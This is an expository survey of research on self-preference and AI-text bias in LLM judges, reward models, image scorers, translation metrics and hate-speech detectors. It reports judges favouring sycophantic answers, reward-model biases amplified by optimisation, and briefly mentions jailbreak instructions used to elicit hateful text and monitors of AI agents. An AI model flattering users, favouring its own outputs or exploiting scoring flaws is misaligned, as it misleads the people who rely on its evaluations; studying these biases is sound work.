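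### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles, then compared their summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model which summary was better and which one it had written. The main prompts did not identify the writers, so any preference had to come from the text, unlike in self-attribution bias. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative came from a person.

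The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples of one task. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models recognised their own text more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, and the relationship was roughly linear. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning, so an improvement in quality is unlikely to explain why the models favoured their own.

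Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Models they fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths, followed the same trend. Position bias may partly explain this correlation. When the order of the summaries was swapped, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%. A model that always picks the second summary scores 50% on both recognition and preference when averaged over both orders, so training that merely weakened this habit could have raised both scores together.

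Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that a judge may prefer its own text without recognising it. Judges may favour text with low perplexity, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. They tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to the same request. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge would choose its own response more often than another model's response with the same advantage in perplexity. Authorship made no clear difference for four of the six open models they tested, and those four also favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test the explanation on the model with the strongest self-preference.

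### Why raw figures mislead

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge agrees | people prefer the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees | people prefer the other answer)

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of 278 pairs, or 42.4%. GPT-4's bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.52. A judge that agrees equally often in both cases scores zero, and three of the eight models scored below zero.

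This is better than counting how often a judge picks its own answer, but it can still give an accurate judge a high bias score. Suppose a model's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and people pick the better answer 90% of the time. People then prefer the model's answer in 86% of pairs, and a judge that never makes a mistake agrees with them in 99% of those. In most of the remaining pairs, people preferred the other answer by mistake, so the perfect judge agrees with them only 32% of the time. Its bias score is the difference, 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4's even though the judge has no bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs that Wataoka and colleagues counted, so some of its score may have arisen this way.

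### Using other judges as the reference

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper's DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those three models give the same answers.

In one comparison of answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the reference judges gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 54.5%. Qwen gave them 52.3%, underrating its own answers by 2.2 percentage points, while Llama gave them 50.0%, overrating its own by 4.5. Without the reference judges, Qwen's higher score for its own answers would have looked like bias towards them.

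The smallest models had the highest DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference, but a very weak judge may just be guessing. A judge that guessed at random would give its own answers a win rate of about 50%. If those answers deserved a win rate of 8%, the judge would have a DBG score of 42 points without favouring its own answers.

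In a test of the role of style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style and was removed from the reference judges. Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when its answers and those of its 70B counterpart were both in an "attractive" style. A humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.4 to 5.9. This suggests that style accounts for part of self-preference. But rewriting may also have brought the answers closer in quality, which would move the reference win rate towards 50% and lower the score of any judge that partly guesses.

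The method depends on the reference judges, which may have biases of their own. In a check on 100 pairs, one model's overall win rate was 66% according to these judges and 63% according to people. The judges agreed with people on 74% of individual pairs.

### Tasks with right and wrong answers

Tasks with checkable answers provide a more reliable standard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models solve maths problems, answer factual questions and write code. Each model then compared its answers with those of seven other models. More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks.

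Much of this preference was warranted. In maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose only the judge's answer is correct on 95 problems, and only its rival's is correct on five. If the judge picks its own answer on all 95 and on four of the five, 96% of those picks are correct, but it has missed four of its five errors.

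A judge that always picked its own answer would do almost as well on the first measure, scoring 95%. This also weakens the study's finding that models which answer more accurately are better judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured judging accuracy on pairs that included the judge's own answer, so a model that always chose its own would appear to judge better the more questions it answered correctly.

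### A stricter test

Even a judge that picks its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. If it misunderstood the question, another model's wrong answer might convince it just as easily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

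In both cases, the judge compares the worse answer with the same better answer. The researchers applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
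| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B picked inferior answers about half the time, whether they were its own or another model's, as it would if it were guessing. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were each more likely to pick another model's inferior summary than its own. This casts doubt on the early evidence from news summaries, although the test covered only summaries that GPT-5 had judged inferior.

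With the control applied, 51% of judge-task combinations still showed statistically significant self-preference, with an excess of 1 to 23 points. The control accounted for 89.6% of the original figure on average, but that average includes results that turned negative, so it understates the remaining effect in many cases.

One objection is that the other models' answers might have been wrong in less convincing ways. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and got similar results with more statistical uncertainty. Some samples were small, such as the 20 inferior answers behind the result for Qwen2.5-72B in maths.

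The stricter test also weakens the case for having judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, a common remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the new control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models sometimes favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

### Judges that undervalue their own work

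Language models can also be biased against their own answers when choosing between answers of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. The researchers compared how often a judge picked its own answer with how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own.

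LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine undervalued them and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 had trouble identifying the better answer even when the gap in quality was large, so their results mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four undervalued them by more than eight, and three fell in between.

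Subtracting the baseline mainly corrects for position bias, although Yang and colleagues say it removes general preferences for style. The baseline counts both answers in a pair as possible targets, so it is about half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. A judge that likes and writes detailed answers will still appear to favour itself. The definition of equal quality is also rough, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

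A model's self-preference can also depend on the task. Llama 3.3 70B undervalued its own answers by 15 points on the general requests in this study, but showed one of the largest positive self-preferences on factual questions in Roytburg and colleagues' test. So a developer cannot assume that a judge that is fair on one task will be fair on another.

### A shared taste for AI text

A judge that prefers its own text to a human's may simply prefer AI text in general. Laurito and colleagues' experiment can separate the two, because the five models that wrote its AI texts were also its judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* analyses the results with this equation:

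share = average + generator effect + judge effect + γ × own + error

The share is how often a judge picks one generator's text over the human text. The generator effect is high if every judge often picks that model's text, and the judge effect is high if a judge often picks AI text, whichever model wrote it. "Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the AI text and 0 otherwise, so γ is a judge's extra preference for its own text. With all 25 combinations of generator and judge, γ equals the average share for judges assessing their own text minus the average for judges assessing another model's text.

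For products, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 0.013. The premium was −0.010 for paper abstracts and 0.054 for films. The pooled estimate was 0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.008 to 0.046). A permutation test for whether this could be chance shuffled which judge counted as each generator's own. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.14.

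The experiment would have had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05, but it could easily have missed one of 0.02. The shared preference was much larger. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, which supports the paper's conclusion that the models had a common preference for AI text.

Llama 3.1 70B looked biased against its own product descriptions, mainly because position decided 72% of its choices involving them, compared with 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. When position did not decide the choice, it treated its own descriptions much like the others.

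Dmitrij Żatuchin, the paper's author, discloses that he runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and that the existence of a shared taste bears on that business. The data are public, so other researchers can check the calculations.

### Models from the same family

A judge may also favour text by a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, each with a larger and a smaller model, on 194 prompts. No model judged its own text. The table shows each family's average score, where a win counts as 100% and a tie as 50%.

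| Family | Its answers, judged by its own family | Other families' answers, judged by this family | Its answers, judged by other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

To test whether a judge favors its own model family, it is fairer to have different judges score the same answers than to compare one judge's scores across families, whose answers differ in quality. When the answers were kept the same, every family scored higher with its own judge, and the gain ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing scores across families gave the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge almost none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's were the weakest.

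Two human annotators also compared some of the answers without knowing which models had written them. Adjusting for their verdicts did not reduce the family effect. But the annotators agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

Familiarity seems to explain much of this effect. Judges had a perplexity of about 2 on text from their own family and 4 on text from other families, where lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to them. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this familiarity, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. This is consistent with judges favouring text because they find it predictable, but does not prove it. Related models may also have learned similar ideas of what makes a good answer.

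The family effect is consistent with the small premium in Laurito and colleagues' data. Their judges chose between AI and human text, while the judges that showed the family effect chose between two AI answers. Laurito and colleagues also tested only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results provide little evidence about model families.

Training can create a similar link between models from different developers. Companies often train a new model (the student) on answers from an existing one (the teacher). In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of the same base model, each on a different teacher's answers to 30,000 prompts. The teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then judged the students' answers.

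The preference leakage score measures how much better students do when their own teacher is the judge. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

For students based on Qwen2.5-14B, the score on a set of difficult requests was 37.1% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, 25.4% with Llama and Gemini, and 1.0% with GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on a Mistral model showed the same pattern. All the large scores involved Gemini, and it is impossible to tell from the score which judge in a pair was responsible. The study is good evidence that a judge's relation to the training data can matter, but not that every teacher favours its students.

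### Hiring

These biases could affect job applicants, since employers use language models to screen résumés and applicants use them to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was widespread. Several language models produced new versions of each résumé, then compared their own versions with the human originals and other models' versions. The main commercial and open models showed a bias of 67% to 82% against the human résumés, on a measure based on standard definitions of fairness.

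The meaning of that figure depends on how well the study controlled for quality. Comparing two versions of one résumé keeps the applicant's career the same, but the rewrite can be clearer or add new claims. Xu, Li and Jiang say that the bias remains after they control for content quality. If that control missed some of the improvement in the writing, part of the measured bias would be a justified preference for better writing. This is a concern because earlier research that they cite found that software help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring.

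The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If a human-written résumé had a 20% chance of making the shortlist, one written with the employer's model would have roughly a 25% to 32% chance. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias against human résumés by 17% to 63%.

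Much of this bias may be a general preference for AI writing. GPT-4o had the strongest bias against human résumés, but it did not consistently prefer its own versions to those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, with a measured bias of 69% against Llama 3.3 70B's versions and 28% against GPT-4o's. An applicant might therefore benefit from using any of several models if the employer screens résumés with GPT-4o, but would do best to use DeepSeek-V3 if the employer does.

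## Reward models and other learned quality scores

Developers use reward models to train language models, so a bias in a reward model's scores can spread to everything those language models write. Several features of AI writing are known to raise these scores. Researchers have rarely tested whether reward models rank worse AI text above better human text, and there is clearer evidence from translation metrics, a related tool.

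### Learning from pairs

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one of which an annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training reduces the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose response A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7. If the annotator preferred A, P is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If the annotator preferred B, P is 38% and the loss is 0.97, so training makes a larger change to the two scores, raising B's relative to A's. Once the preferred response leads by two points, P is 88%, the loss is 0.13, and training on that pair changes the scores little.

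A reward model's training data records which response the annotator preferred but not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) explains that a single choice may reflect helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness at once. The model may then learn a surface pattern, such as length, that often accompanies the preferred response.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of two responses had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model given only this feature would fit these choices best by adding ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345), or 0.64 points, to the score of the response with the list. When only one response used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to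 a bonus of 0.18 points.

The bonus for lists makes sense on average if lists often make answers clearer. But if the model also applies it to a list that adds nothing, a response that should score 0.4 points below the alternative will score 0.24 points above it. A real reward model takes the whole response as input and can partly learn when a list helps, provided the training data contain enough useless lists that annotators rejected.

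Much of the data used to train reward models contains little human writing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely available set of about 270,000 comparisons in which language models wrote both responses and GPT-4o picked the better one. Such pairs can teach a reward model to choose between two AI answers, but they include no comparisons between a novelist's plain paragraph and a polished AI one. The model's score for the novelist's paragraph is therefore an extrapolation and could be too high or too low. Reward scores can also reveal whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *ReMoDetect* (2024) turns a reward model into a detector of AI text by training it further to widen the gap between its scores for AI and human writing.

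### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features common in AI responses: length, list-style structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite a response to each of 100 requests to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They paired the two rewrites so that both versions would share the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the reference. Four reward models trained on Skywork data and three LLM judges compared the same pairs.

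The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness, and best on structure, with about 15% disagreement. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so the high rate does not show a strong bias. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and reward models slightly less often than people.

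Across the five features, exaggeration had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people mildly disliked what the reward model favored. Some of the disagreement is probably human error, because three votes per pair are a noisy standard. The experiment shows that reward models overvalue some habits of AI writing, which would give AI text an advantage over human text without those habits. It did not test human text, since a language model wrote both versions of every response.

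As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They trained the reward models to keep preferring the other response. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not been overrating those last two features, so the extra training made them penalize both too heavily. The models' average score on a standard benchmark barely changed.

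### A lean towards the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model seems to keep some of that model's preferences. Malik and colleagues used reward models to rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, comparing ranks because reward models use different scales. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family of open models derived from Llama) each ranked their own base model's responses slightly higher than the other reward models did. Differences in quality cannot explain this, since all the reward models ranked the same responses.

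The lean remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. Reward models also favoured Tulu more when they were trained on preferences that included Tulu's responses. This resembles the family effect in LLM judges. Like that effect, it concerns comparisons between AI responses, so it does not show how these reward models would score a person's answer.

The base model also affects how useful a reward model is in training, so a reward model with a higher benchmark score can produce a worse language model. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, its average score on a set of tasks was 54.1. A Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9% on RewardBench 2 raised the average only to 54.5, while a Tulu-based one that scored 49.8% raised it to 60.2.

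### Correcting for format

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to remove format bias without retraining the reward model. Their method, CIRM, targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the request. It uses 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with each feature. When the model scores a new response, CIRM fixes those neurons, fewer than 2% of the model's total, at their median values so that format affects the score less.

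The table compares CIRM with a penalty of 0.001 points per character, using the reward model FsfairX. It shows how often the model picked the correct response in a benchmark.

| Correction | Correct response is longer | Correct response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

CIRM did no harm here but corrected very little. The length penalty closed much more of the gap, though it slightly reduced accuracy when the longer response was right. On a harder test, in which the better response had the plainer style, CIRM raised the accuracy of a second reward model from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered that of FsfairX from 49.8% to 49.0%. The length penalty raised the second model's accuracy to 51.3% and FsfairX's to 59.6%, but both models then did worse when the better response was more stylish.

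### Human and AI creative writing

Creative writing allows a more direct test, because experts have compared human passages with AI ones. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets, most of them with expert judges, into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments about which of two passages is better. Some pairs have one human and one AI passage, and others have two passages from the same source. Language models asked to pick the better passage scored from slightly below 50% to a few points above it, and did especially badly on human–AI pairs. In one example, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022.

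An LLM can judge creative writing poorly even when all of it is written by humans. On the human stories alone, Tutone and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise between their LLM judge's ratings and people's.

There is less evidence on reward models. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that general-purpose reward models also performed close to chance on their benchmark, but the benchmark mixes human–AI pairs with other kinds, so this result does not show whether the errors favoured AI prose. Even a high score on human–AI pairs could mislead, because if experts prefer the human passage in nearly every pair, a program can do well just by recognising AI prose and marking it down. A convincing test would also need pairs in which experts prefer the AI passage.

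The same problem affects Chakrabarty and colleagues' own reward models. The training data paired AI paragraphs with versions that professional writers had edited, and the best model reached 74% on the benchmark. In a separate test on new text, nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time. Since the edited version was always the better one in training, the model may have learned partly to spot unedited AI prose. *LitBench* (2025) supports the broader case for specialised training, because its reward models for creative writing beat the best general LLM judge, which was right 73% of the time.

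Whether a reward model's preference for AI prose counts as an error also depends on whose judgment is the reference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers from creative writing programmes compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time. After further training on an author's complete works, the models won 62% of the experts' votes. The 131 lay judges preferred AI writing in both cases.

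In a similar experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 general readers chose the prompted models' text for its quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. Their agreement with one another was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the experts' kappa was 0.41. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices could accurately reproduce their average taste and still give higher scores to text the experts would judge worse.

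### Photographs and generated images

Image generators have reward models too, and many were trained only on generated images. PickScore, for example, was trained on about 500,000 comparisons of AI images. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), PickScore's score depends much more on how attractive an image is than on how well it fits the request. A newer model, HPSv3, was trained on real images as well as generated ones.

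*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) reports that HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 points, while typical attractive AI images get around 10 to 15. One painting is weak evidence, so the paper also tests requests for deliberately unattractive pictures. For one such request, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a noisy, badly lit image that followed it and 11.56 to a clean image that ignored it. AI generated both images, so the comparison shows a preference for conventional beauty but doesn't show that HPSv3 scores AI images above photographs.

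Some of the bias comes from the people who supply the preferences. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), 47 participants ranked faces they believed were all AI-generated, though half were photographs. Even when comparing two photographs, they tended to rank the more attractive face higher, including when asked only about image quality.

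The researchers used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with chess-style ratings. Attractive AI faces finished 124 rating points ahead of less attractive photographs, equivalent to winning about 67% of contests. Attractive photographs finished only 12 rating points ahead of less attractive AI faces, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller in that contest (9.8 points out of 100, compared with 33.8). Attractiveness therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a face was AI-generated or photographed.

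Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial attributes, such as age and hair colour, one at a time. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, but not for two scoring models without such training. An AI image can therefore outscore a more realistic photograph because generated faces are often attractive, even if the reward model does not give images higher scores for being AI-generated.

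### Machine and human translation

Translation comes closer to a fair comparison, because the human and the AI translate the same text. Older metrics such as BLEU count how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Newer ones, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and some versions need no reference.

The problem predates today's language models. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) compared published translations of novels with Google Translate's versions. BLEU scored Google's version higher more than 60% of the time, although professionals had edited the human translations. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored the human version higher 53.6% of the time. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that metric scores matched expert ratings much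 less closely when human translations were included with the machine ones, because the experts clearly rated the human translations higher.

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human* (2026) repeated the comparison with recent systems. Readers generally preferred the human translation when they clearly agreed, but every metric gave the machine translation a better average score:

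| Metric | Machine | Human | Better score | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 0.996 | 0.920 | higher | −0.124 |
| MetricX-QE | 8.347 | 8.657 | lower | −0.075 |
| MetricX-QE, by paragraph | 5.184 | 5.671 | lower | −0.216 |
| COMETKIWI, by paragraph | 0.760 | 0.722 | higher | −0.318 |

The metrics thus tended to reverse the readers' ranking. All four correlations are negative, though weak, so following a metric would be slightly worse than choosing at random. One likely cause is that these metrics were trained on routine translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites evidence that some metrics give higher scores to literal renderings of idioms, and that LLM judges may penalise creative solutions.

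The machine version may still be better in some respects. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translation had overtaken the human reference in accuracy but remained clearly behind in fluency. A metric that favours the machine version could therefore be reliable for manuals but not for novels, where readers care more about how the prose sounds.

### How training amplifies a preference

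A small bonus for a feature can have a large effect once developers optimise for the score. The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain a list, and all responses would score the same except that lists get a bonus of any size. The highest-scoring of four responses then contains a list 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and the highest-scoring of 16 does so 97% of the time.

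Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving too far from the original model. If a feature adds b points to the score and is unrelated to everything else the reward model values, complete optimisation changes its odds like this:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(b ÷ β)

With the 0.64-point bonus for lists and a β of 1, the share of responses with lists rises from 20% to 32%. With a β of 0.05, which Malik and colleagues used in their main experiments, nearly every response would have a list. Real training stops before this limit, and lists would lower the score where they clearly made an answer worse, but the formula shows how a mild preference for lists can lead a model to use them habitually.

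Shinoda and colleagues' results show the effect on length. They had reward models choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models to prefer the best responses to the worst. The table gives the average length of the language models' answers in characters.

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,968 | 1,507 |
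| GRM | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,571 | 1,400 |
| GRM with CIRM | 2,201 | 1,739 |
| FsfairX | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 1,881 | 1,611 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 2,345 | 1,923 |

Training with the uncorrected reward models lengthened answers by 11% to 28%. With the length penalty, answers became shorter than before training in three of the four cases, which suggests that the scores caused much of the growth. CIRM hardly affected length, although the models trained with it did better on a benchmark that adjusts for length.

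*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared seven models in a blind evaluation by human experts. The model trained with a general reward model wrote by far the longest answers. An LLM judge tended to score such answers higher, but the experts found them wordy and liked them less. A developer who relied on the LLM judge to check the training would have missed the problem, because the judge and the reward model were both biased toward length.

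Optimising images for a reward score can override the user's request. Mannering and colleagues asked image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face", then repeatedly adjusted the random noise each image starts from to raise its score from the reward model HPSv2.1. After 20 adjustments, a separate model's average attractiveness rating for one generator's faces had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward score had also risen, although the images now showed the opposite of what the prompt asked for.

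## Detectors of hate speech and false news

Platforms use classifiers to decide whether a post is hateful or an article is false. Developers trained many of these detectors on text written by people. Researchers have found that such detectors can both miss harmful AI text and flag harmless AI text.

### Learning how people write harmful things

A typical detector reads only the text, estimates the probability that it is harmful, and flags it if the estimate is above a cutoff. During training, it learns which features go with the "harmful" label. Some of these, such as slurs, are part of the harm, while others only tend to accompany it.

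Suppose 60% of hateful human posts and 10% of harmless ones contain swearing. Swearing then multiplies the odds that a human post is hateful by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1). If a language model swears in half of its harmless text, swearing can at most double the odds (1 ÷ 0.5), even if the model swears in all of its hateful text. A detector that still multiplies the odds by six will flag a lot of harmless AI text.

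A detector can also make the opposite error. If most false articles in its training data are emotional and carelessly written, it may pass an AI-written falsehood in calm newspaper prose, because it has learned the style of false articles written by people and cannot check the facts.

### Four error rates

A detector can make two kinds of error on text from two sources, so a fair test needs four error rates.

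| Source | Harmful or false text | Harmless or true text |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Miss rate: how often the detector passes a person's abuse or falsehood | False-alarm rate: how often it flags a person's legitimate writing |
| AI | Miss rate: how often it passes AI-written abuse or falsehood | False-alarm rate: how often it flags legitimate AI text, such as a journalist's AI-edited draft |

A detector is lenient towards AI text if it has a higher miss rate and a lower false-alarm rate on AI text than on human text, and harsh if the reverse is true. If both rates are higher for AI text, the detector is worse at telling good AI text from bad. The same four rates apply to monitors that watch an AI agent's actions.

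Overall accuracy combines the four:

accuracy = 1 − (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + p₄e₄)

Each e is the error rate in one cell of the table, and each p is that cell's share of the test items. If the test has no true AI-written articles, for example, the detector could flag every such article in real use without changing its measured accuracy.

### Hate speech by people and by language models

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and women, both with and without instructions meant to override the models' safeguards. At least two researchers labelled each response, with a third brought in for disagreements. After refusals were removed, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless samples remained. The human-written posts used for comparison came from an existing collection from Reddit,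 Twitter and YouTube.

The researchers tested eight detectors, including Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and TweetHate, which was trained on tweets. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful items that the detector flags). Each score is the average of the F1 for hateful text and the F1 for harmless text, and a perfect score is 1.

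| Detector | Human posts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| Moderation | 0.632 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.595 | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.543 | 0.700 | 0.584 |
| LFTW | 0.660 | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| TweetHate | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| HSBERT | 0.548 | 0.813 | 0.606 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.558 | 0.773 | 0.613 |

Across all six language models, detectors scored higher on AI text than on human posts in 46 of 48 comparisons. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) similarly reports that toxicity detection was 20% more accurate on GPT-3 text than on human text.

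All eight detectors did worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's, and Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models. Perspective, though, did worse because of false alarms. It flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. The published scores and sample counts imply that it also caught slightly more of GPT-4's hateful samples, about 98% compared with 94% for GPT-3.5.

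One likely reason is that 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Instructions that override a model's safeguards can make it swear even in harmless answers, so Perspective would probably raise fewer false alarms on GPT-4's ordinary output.

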